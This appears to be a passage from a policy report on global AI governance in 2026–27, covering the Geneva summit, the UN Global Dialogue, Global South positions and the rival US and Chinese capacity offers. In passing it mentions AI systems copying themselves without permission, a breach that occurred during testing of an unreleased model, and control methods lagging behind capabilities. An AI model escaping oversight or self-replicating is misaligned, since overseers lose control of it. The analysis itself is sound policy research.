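The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It will be at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, gives two priorities under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust": AI as a source of "prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings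 back the word "safe", but the Swiss government has not said whether this covers severe harm from frontier models. It says the plan is open enough to adapt to a fast-moving field.

Earlier remarks suggest a broad meaning. When Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, announced the dates in July 2026, he spoke on behalf of about 40 countries in a coalition on internet freedom and listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). He also said Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries.

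The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of preparing the Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. It also promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, a pointed assurance after New Delhi, where companies were so prominent.

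Officials began asking for ideas for the 2027 Geneva summit in the spring. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports an invitation-only discussion with two Swiss ambassadors on 1 April and 55 written submissions. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland start talks on an institution modelled on CERN that would audit AI models independently for the whole world. Only large companies and a few state institutes can afford such work now. The institution would give developing countries and small firms access to the tools and a part in the testing, so it could serve the aims of both development and catastrophic risk reduction. Gianotti's background makes her well suited to raise the idea, but the Swiss government has not adopted it.

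The New Delhi declaration has no means of holding anyone to its principles. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN's Global Dialogue, rather than the next summit, to fill that gap with measurable indicators and transparency rules. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Swiss member of parliament Andrey (2026) wrote on 25 November that the Geneva summit must produce results, not just a nice group photo. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

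## The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, about a year before the Swiss summit and in the same exhibition centre. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations took part alongside the 163 national delegations, by CADE's count. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations did not negotiate a text, so the best evidence of participants' positions is in the written submissions, the delegations' statements and the summary that the co-chairs published in September.

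### What the written consultation measured

The co-chairs spent six months consulting before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. In a press release for the opening, the UN (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

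According to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN issued a call for written views to inform the Geneva session. Organisations and individuals chose whether to reply, and the UN did not draw a sample. The form listed the seven themes that the General Assembly had given the Dialogue in resolution 79/325. Respondents could select up to four that reflected their priorities "for urgent action and active engagement". Two coalitions that represent civil society in developing countries, the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum, chose as follows.

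| Theme on the form | Global South Alliance | Global Digital Justice Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes |
| AI capacity-building | No | Yes |
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Yes | Yes |
| Interoperability of governance approaches | Yes | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | No | No |
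| Open-source software, open data and open models | No | No |

A ranking from such a form gives the order of the themes but not how far apart they are. Suppose 90 of 100 governments choose capacity-building and 85 choose safety, and the numbers are reversed for 100 companies. The two groups would have opposite rankings but nearly the same opinions, since at least 75 respondents in each would have chosen both. The wording of the question also matters. A ministry might choose capacity-building because it plans to work on that subject, even if it believes safety is more important.

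The only published breakdown of the submissions by region and type of respondent is in Aneja and Gupta (2026), *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article for the Global Network Initiative. It reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Governments can only have been a small minority, since one submission from each of the 193 UN members would have made up about 13 per cent of the total.

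These figures make it hard to dismiss the preference for safety as purely Western. But they do not show how African civil society or Asian companies voted, because the breakdown covers region and type separately. Asia also includes Japan, South Korea and China, which have frontier developers or safety institutes.

Governments' preference for capacity-building is easier to explain. The G77 makes up about 69 per cent of the UN's members, so a ranking that counted governments equally would mostly reflect the views of developing countries. A survey weighted by computing power would probably produce a quite different ranking.

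The result is least informative about frontier risk, because a respondent could add to the count for safety while objecting to a focus on frontier risk. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, proposed grouping human rights, transparency and human oversight with safe AI under the single heading "AI Safety". The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a very different definition, in which trustworthy AI requires democratic oversight and public accountability. The Alliance's members chose the safety theme but, in the same submission, asked the UN to move beyond the "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" of earlier summits.

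The ranking therefore does not show that the public fears catastrophe more than governments do, or that governments are indifferent to safety.

### The G77 and China position

Uruguay, speaking in Geneva for the G77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It argued that AI can improve health, schools, farming and public administration, but only if developing countries have the infrastructure, money and technology they need, and the "policy space" to choose their own rules.

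The group also has a more ambitious view of the AI divide than a simple lack of access. It expects the next divide to separate countries that can shape the technology, by developing it, governing it and adapting it, from those that can only use it. It makes four proposals:

- making capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, with help for universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses
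- putting into practice the voluntary financing options that Guterres had described in 2025
- using the Dialogue to match countries with partners and expertise
- connecting the work of the scientific panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies

Safety comes after all four. The group recognises the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and calls transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential. It adds that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can carry them out.

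This condition is the closest the bloc came to issue linkage in Geneva. Developing countries would apply the principles if others helped pay for the means to do so. The condition is practical, since a government without trained auditors cannot check an algorithm for bias, even if it has endorsed the principles. But the offer is incomplete as a bargain, because the group does not name a payer or a sum, or say which duties a country would accept once the support arrived. The principles it lists also concern the use of AI in society, so applying all of them would not oblige any developer to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

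The statement does not mention loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks or frontier models. A common position among 134 governments leaves out many things that individual members support, so these omissions need not mean that the bloc opposes the whole subject. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a comparison of the delegations' statements by three legal scholars, points out that the bloc did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom either. Yet Uruguay, which delivered the bloc's text, referred to international human rights law when speaking for itself. Similarly, Pakistan was later open to calls to slow frontier AI.

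The omission is still a sign of the group's priorities, because the group did mention information integrity, environmental responsibility and a new concept called "Data for Development". It judges the Dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gain "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". By that standard, a worldwide agreement to test dangerous models would not count as a success unless it also brought them money or technology.

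The group's request for help with regulators gives safety advocates one obvious opening, since the same officials could learn to evaluate models. The group's statement does not require this training, so governments would have to write it into the funding.

### Red lines from the Global South

Civil society groups from the Global South asked for stricter rules than Southern governments did. The Global South Alliance called agreement on "AI red lines" a critical outcome for the Dialogue. A red line is a limit that governments set in advance, beyond which a system or use is unacceptable whatever its benefits. The Alliance also wanted a shared understanding of how to impose moratoria, which suspend a use until adequate safeguards exist. Global Partners Digital (2026) and five Latin American and African organisations also listed red lines among their priorities for the Dialogue.

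Hinton, Zaremba and the other signatories of the September 2025 letter had also used the term "red lines", but the two groups would draw them in different places. Many safety advocates want limits on what a model can do, such as copying itself without permission or giving real help with a biological weapon. These limits bind the developer. The Alliance bases its red lines on the risk that applications and practices pose to human rights, democracy and social well-being. Its rules would mostly bind whoever uses the system, such as a police force or a welfare agency.

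That difference may help explain why the G77 and China did not adopt the idea. Governments of developing countries run few frontier laboratories, but all of them run police forces and many are buying AI for public services. The Alliance's red lines would therefore restrict these governments, while a limit on dangerous capabilities would mostly restrict American and Chinese companies. In principle, the bloc should find a limit on dangerous capabilities easier to accept.

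However, the Alliance distrusts the language of catastrophic risk. Its members want governance based on "lived realities", such as exploitative data work and unequal access to education, and they think earlier summits concentrated on hypothetical dangers. The complaint was reasonable about Bletchley in 2023 but weaker by the summer of 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), summarises a July discussion in which participants were already citing a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

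The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), written for the July meeting, comes closer to connecting development with catastrophic risk. The Alliance asks for funding for evaluations in many languages, independent audits, and regional testing facilities run by institutions in developing countries. These would let local people check a system before a government uses it in health, education, migration or policing. The facilities could also test a general-purpose model's safeguards against misuse, if its developer gave them enough access. Unlike the G77, the Alliance specifies a kind of capacity that would directly produce safety work.

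### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The Global Digital Justice Forum proposed that the UN recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic rule of AI governance. The idea comes from environmental law, and governments wrote it into the UN climate convention in 1992. Under the convention, every state has a duty to protect the climate, but rich states must do more because they caused more of the damage and can better afford the remedy.

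The Forum applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that the digital economy has long taken resources from the South and that the South has suffered most of the lasting harm. It wants a public international fund to build AI capabilities in the South through a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres with a central hub. It says private investors avoid the high-risk, low-return projects that such infrastructure requires.

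Differentiated duties could suit safety advocates. If duties rise with capability, most of the testing falls to the few states that host frontier developers, while a country like Kenya might only have to report incidents and cooperate with investigations. Poorer countries would then have less reason to see a safety agreement as a barrier to their development.

China makes it difficult to copy the climate convention's categories for AI. The convention places China among the developing countries, with lighter duties than the United States or Germany, but China has the second-largest share of AI computing power. Governments could sort countries by computing power instead, but they could then no longer use the historical argument on which the Forum relies. The climate record is also discouraging. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits only for richer countries, and the United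 States refused to ratify it partly for that reason.

The Forum is stricter on safety than most governments that call themselves safety-minded. It rejects voluntary commitments and wants a "precautionary approach", in which regulators act on a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess them before release and undergo audits afterwards. The Forum does not single out catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but its rules would cover frontier models if governments classed them as high-risk.

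### The scientific panel's preliminary report

The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue and presented it in the opening plenary. The panel's 40 members worked on it for three months. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and the flourishing of children.

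According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly 10 per cent for the rest of the world. The panel attributes the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to the technology.

It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling such systems lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow about three to eight times larger in a year, so an annual report will often be out of date before the next one appears. The panel also warns that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

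The panel did not recommend any policies. The General Assembly had ruled recommendations out, and the panel's co-chairs said that making them would politicise its work. Delegations drew different conclusions from that work.

The G77 and China used the findings on concentration to argue that the report "confirms, through scientific evidence" concerns that developing countries had raised for years, and that it justifies a move to investment and implementation. Their statement does not mention the finding on control methods.

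Safety advocates relied mostly on that second finding. IISD led its account of the week with the warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, had jointly led the Dialogue's discussions on safety. In September, they used the panel's work to argue for a stronger link between scientists and diplomats. Finlay (2026) explains in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the scientists and the negotiators were working on separate tracks, and that the evidence needed a formal way into the UN's consultations.

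Some speakers combined the two findings. One, in a UN transcript of the Dialogue, argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because whoever owns the computers has more influence over which risks researchers measure, which benchmarks others accept and which languages they test. By this reasoning, spreading computing power would improve safety science, because more people could check the claims of the leading companies. This is a better argument for linking development and catastrophic risk than the usual appeal to fairness, but it applies only if the new computing power goes to evaluators. A government that uses it to run a chatbot for farmers, for example, may do a great deal of good without learning anything about how to control AI.

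Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in the July discussion thought the panel's diagnosis for the UN went beyond capacity-building to cover safety and security. The panel could have left these topics out, so their inclusion is one of the clearest gains for safety advocates in any UN forum so far.

### Whether the panel is independent

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues disputed the panel's standing in a Tech Policy Press article that Tanner and colleagues cite. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed a scientific panel. They claim in the title that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". This is a weaker charge than bias, because a panel can reach sound conclusions and still fail to show outsiders that governments and companies did not influence them.

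The appointment process gives some reason for concern, because governments had the final say on the members and Ukraine had already objected to one nominee's links to the Russian state.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, report that Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the panel's work on management, governance and reliability in Geneva. Song said that unequal infrastructure had left countries in the Global South short of the means to assess technology, audit its safety and set standards. He then credited China with systematically building AI capacity through the UN. His point about infrastructure follows from the panel's findings, while his point about China is Chinese foreign policy. Xinhua had an interest in linking the two, so the article may exaggerate how closely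 Song linked them.

A government that thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated could also say that Bengio, one of the world's best-known safety advocates, brought his own concerns to the UN. The panel's broad membership offers some protection against both charges, since 40 people, drawn from every UN region, had to accept the findings on concentration and on control. Published rules for handling evidence and disagreement, which Britain had requested in February, would offer more.

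### Four areas of convergence

Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a preview from UN News, described the central question of the Geneva meeting as whether AI could benefit everyone without catastrophic harm. At the meeting, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities. The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

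These areas correspond loosely to the four clusters of themes that the co-chairs had used to organise the meeting.

| Cluster, in order | Area of convergence |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential |
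| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with interoperability | Nobody can govern AI alone, so governments need interoperable approaches, with the UN as a place to convene |
| Human rights and human oversight | Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system |

None of the four areas concerns frontier risk. The co-chairs mention risks in general terms in the first, but they do not list dangerous capabilities, testing before release, incident reports or loss of control among the points of convergence. The meeting had a cluster on safety, but the only point in the list that clearly reflects it is interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together. CADE's list of recurring themes in the summary is similar, with AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

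The General Assembly had put safe AI first among the Dialogue's seven topics, but the co-chairs moved it to the third cluster, behind opportunities and divides. Aneja and Gupta criticise that order. They think the UN assumes that more access to AI is always desirable, which leaves little room to ask who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky technology", or whether AI helps development at all. Both work at Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, so their criticism of the capacity-building frame comes from within the Global South. They want the UN to set mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for frontier companies.

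Agreement on the AI divide was predictable, because every government can accept that the divide exists and the co-chairs call investment "essential" without naming who should invest. Their summary uses slightly firmer language than the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention the divide, but it carries less weight because no government endorses a co-chairs' summary.

The G77 and China had not mentioned child protection in their statement, but Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in his opening speech, and Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, warned about sexual deepfakes. Three weeks earlier, G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors. The harm is already visible in rich and poor countries. A rule against it does not limit who may build a powerful model, so American companies and developing countries have little to lose.

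Safety advocates could learn from this that a safety subject can reach every region when governments have seen the harm at home and the remedy does not look like a way to keep them from the technology. Governments do not yet see most frontier risks that way. The success of child protection is also a danger for safety advocates, because governments could claim to have dealt with AI safety when they have dealt with only this part of it.

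Disagreement about the Dialogue's purpose also kept the list general. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". They had already needed to keep the support of all member states when they designed the clusters. EJIL: Talk! found that delegations often called for coordination or minimal rules but offered few ideas about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. The scholars saw universal access to AI and the ability to govern it as the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

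The American position made a firmer outcome less likely. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House technology adviser, though Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and AI that preserves liberty. The United States therefore took part only at working level, although it has three quarters of the computing power that the panel had counted. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

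### What the safety co-leads wanted

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay drew much more definite conclusions from Geneva than the official co-chairs did. They called for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols, and monitor and report incidents. These proposals are close to Seoul's frontier-risk programme, and a minister from a developing country supports them. Costa Rica has repeatedly helped connect the development and catastrophic-risk frames. It also led the UN talks on the panel with Spain and started the OECD toolkit.

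One proposal was for the UN to build a common reference baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul company commitments and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Countries could then see the minimum that others already expect and decide what to add. This would spare small governments much of the drafting. It would also promote worldwide a set of standards that mostly came from small groups of rich countries, so the G77 might object unless its members could amend them.

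They answer that objection by proposing a trust fund, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups attend the talks. They also propose a few cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators from several countries jointly supervise trials of a new product. The trust fund would cost far less than the $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI capacity, but it would not pay for computers.

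The article appeared on 21 September, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. It therefore shows what the leaders of the safety cluster thought the UN should do once the subject had become urgent, but not that the 163 delegations agreed with them in July.

### The second Dialogue, New York, May 2027

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *SAVE THE DATE* notice names the co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, whom the president of the General Assembly appointed on 16 October. The UN has scheduled the Dialogue back-to-back with its annual forum on science and technology for the development goals, which should make it easier for development officials to attend both.

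The new co-chairs, Williams and Cha, must seek common understandings among governments, a harder task than that of López and Tammsaar, who only had to report what they heard. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is the UN's broad membership, which gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

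The panel will present its next annual report in New York. Jahangir and Hendrix reported that Barbados would host the panel's second in-person meeting in November 2026. The panel is publishing shorter briefs between annual reports. Tanner and colleagues list three subjects for these briefs: the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. None is specifically about frontier risk, although the last could cover safety tests and incident reporting.

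In the consultations, safety advocates could ask governments to reaffirm, for the most capable models, the testing and incident reporting that the General Assembly already encouraged in resolution 78/265. The G77 and China have in effect said that, in return, they would want support for the regulators who must carry out these measures.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups called the Geneva meeting a welcome beginning and recommended a more inclusive second one. But participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the General Assembly has authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more. The New York session will be the last unless governments extend the mandate.

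## Competing offers of AI capacity from China and the United States

The Geneva Dialogue took place between two meetings on rival offers of AI capacity, one from the United States and one from China. On 25 and 26 June 2026 the US government hosted a summit in Washington on AI supply chains, where it and 34 other governments signed a statement on AI partnership. On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. Neither offer requires countries to act on catastrophic risk.

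### How capacity became a contest

China and the United States both gain when other countries build on their technology. A ministry that runs its services on American chips and cloud computing will probably remain a customer for years, and a university that adapts a Chinese model trains its students on Chinese tools. These countries also have things the two powers want, such as critical minerals, ports and votes at the UN.

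China and the United States were already competing to offer AI capacity in 2024, when China led General Assembly resolution 78/311. That September the U.S. State Department announced a partnership with eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, to expand access to AI, especially in developing countries. The department presented the partnership alongside a tool that helps organisations manage the risks AI poses to human rights. China organised a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building and chairs it with Zambia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the group comprises 80 countries and UN entities and runs events and seminars.

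The contest has since become more hostile. In April 2026 the State Department sent its diplomats a cable telling them to warn other governments about Chinese models distilled from American ones, meaning models trained on a stronger model's outputs (GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*). The cable mentioned the "risks" of using such models, but it was mainly about alleged theft.

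### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned of an AI "monopoly", and the Chinese government offered training, research partnerships and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the founding agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes:

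- developing and applying AI that puts people first and is available to all
- expanding cooperation, in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment"
- bridging the AI divide by making technology and services more accessible
- addressing AI risks collectively and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

The wording on a non-discriminatory environment resembles the clause in resolution 78/311 that China's ambassador used against American technology restrictions. The wording on risk gives WAICO a safety purpose, but the agreement provides few means of pursuing it. The organisation's functions include matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development, but not testing models or collecting incident reports. Members could agree on safety tests as part of their work on standards,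 though only for civilian AI. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's three priorities as capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN.

The Chinese government's domestic and international frameworks address the risk of losing control of AI, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference. So the thin safety provisions in WAICO probably reflect a choice about what would attract members.

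Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership, on safety or anything else. The Council, WAICO's governing body, decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and two of three members would form a quorum, so Magliveras points out that two governments could set the rules before most founders have joined.

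Members will pay annual contributions based on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, and the Council may consider their ability to pay. Companies, individuals and other governments may also contribute if the Council approves. These provisions finance the organisation, and in Magliveras's account none of them obliges China to pay for anyone's computing power.

### What China has delivered

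Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members by November. China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reports. It still needed two more ratifications to enter into force, and the organisation was not yet fully operational.

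The July conference in Shanghai produced mostly documents, including a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, one of which is security governance; a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries; and a plan on AI ethics, which the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists among the main outcomes. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but ten of its 29 founding signatories are African.

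The same participants thought Chinese companies had delivered more capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had through their promises. A developer in Nairobi with the necessary hardware can download such a model, adapt it to Swahili and run it without asking permission. In Shanghai, Chinese officials promised to supply more of these models to the world and to pilot ethics reviews of AI (Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026)). But this supply could shrink, because the Chinese government is considering limits on overseas access to some of the country's leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026).

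In July, a Chinese state research academy launched an international effort in Geneva on evaluating AI models, and asked organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and benchmarks. Of China's initiatives, this is the closest to the concerns of safety advocates. Laboratories in developing countries could learn to test models as well as use them if they take part, but so far the academy has only issued an invitation. The effort is separate from WAICO.

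### Chips, minerals and the American "AI stack"

The US government rejects global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi. It told the UN Dialogue in Geneva that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It prefers to offer AI capacity through trade and investment, under agreements that no international body supervises.

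The broadest of these is the AI Opportunity Partnership, the statement signed at the June summit. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments support "pro-growth" regulation, private investment and wider access to computing power. They will also explore jointly exporting their "AI stack" to partner countries. The term usually covers everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to cloud services, models and applications. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to growth over strict regulation, but in the statement they only "support" such policies and "aim" to promote them.

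The statement does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". It refers to "secure and trusted" AI without defining either word. It does not mention the AI divide or offer poorer countries special terms.

Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India joined during the New Delhi summit, is smaller and more practical. Seven countries founded it in December 2025 by signing a declaration on secure supply chains, reproduced in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). Ten more signatories joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 by August. Members take on no legal duties but gain access to shared investment opportunities. The US government wants them to join it in applying export controls.

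Six of Pax Silica's seven founders, all except Israel, agreed at Seoul in 2024 to build a network of AI safety institutes. These governments could have offered to help partners test models, but security in Pax Silica means protection from theft, disruption and economic pressure.

The US government has announced more than it has delivered. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Another $50 million is for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Applications closed in August, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner by mid-November. On 15 November ten governments, including those of India, Qatar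 and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration and proposed five working groups.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results after the June summit. He gives the most credit to the Panama project and the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University. IANS's *AI security* (2026) says the school will develop a curriculum in advanced manufacturing. Factories in a planned industrial zone in the Philippines would also process minerals and package chips.

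These projects could bring jobs and investment, but they would mainly give developing countries a place in the American supply chain. The G77 had asked for the means to shape AI, including help for its members' universities and regulators, and only the training comes close to meeting that request.

The cargo system may also interest safety advocates. Bean notes that tracking shipments could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Governments could use the same records to see who was gathering enough chips to train a frontier model. The US government has not proposed this use, and a system that one power runs to constrain the other would be a poor basis for an agreement between them.

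### Who signed what

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty, not yet in force in mid-November | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement |
| Signatories in summer 2026 | 29, then 37 | 24, then 25 | The US and 34 others |
| Main offer | Training, open models, matching of suppliers and users | Investment in minerals, chips and logistics | Cooperation on growth and joint exports |
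| Safety content | One of four purposes, without a testing function | "Trustworthy systems" as a general aim | None beyond "secure and trusted" AI |

WAICO's founders come mostly from Asia and Africa. They include Algeria, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, as well as four Latin American countries, among them Brazil and Cuba. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight later signatories as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

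Pax Silica's founders were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kazakhstan, the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) joined in June. None of the founders or new members is African. Countries could join the American group and still work through the UN. Costa Rica had led the UN talks on the scientific panel, and El Salvador's ambassador was about to co-chair the Geneva Dialogue.

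The WAICO list also overlaps with earlier alignments. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the warning of catastrophe at Bletchley, and Brazil and Senegal belong to the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both of the rival projects, WAICO and Pax Silica, and the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for it in each. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* records his signature on the American statement in Washington, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records the one in Shanghai three weeks later.

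### Does the rivalry give developing countries bargaining power?

A government with two possible suppliers can refuse poor terms from either, so in theory competition should improve what developing countries get. There are some signs of this. Both powers wanted Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals. The second phase of the American cargo project may include Indonesia, a WAICO founder. Tanner and colleagues report that several firms are turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where the American products are too expensive or hard to get.

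The US government is trying to remove this freedom. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter warning signatories of the AI Opportunity statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with competing initiatives, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that the draft never named China. Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether officials might change the wording. In September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that Kazakhstan was still in both groups and under pressure to choose.

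For now the threat is weak, because most countries would lose little if they were excluded from Pax Silica. Exclusion would matter more if the US government made access to American models depend on membership. Many signatories already want reassurance about access, because the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model earlier in the summer.

There is little evidence that the rivalry has produced better terms. Neither power has visibly raised its offer to a country in response to the other's, and the sums are small. The whole Pax Silica fund would be a quarter of the smallest global fund that Guterres proposed in 2025. Any bargaining power belongs mainly to countries with minerals, ports or large markets. Indonesia and Kazakhstan can use the competition, but Lesotho and Dominica, both WAICO members, probably cannot.

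### Capacity without safety duties

The rivalry could also harm a bargain that combines the two frames. Developing countries that can get AI from China or the United States without accepting a safety rule have less reason to accept one in return for another party's money. In this way, a rival supplier could spoil the invented bargain between Alda and Borea, in which Borea loses 2 from the testing rule and gains 7 from the computing fund.

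The formal terms support this worry. WAICO has no safety requirement for membership, and governments that sign the American statement express support for lighter regulation. Competition also means that if either power adds conditions alone, it may lose partners to the other. If Alda insists on the rule while a rival offers the same computing power without it, Borea saves 2 by going to the rival.

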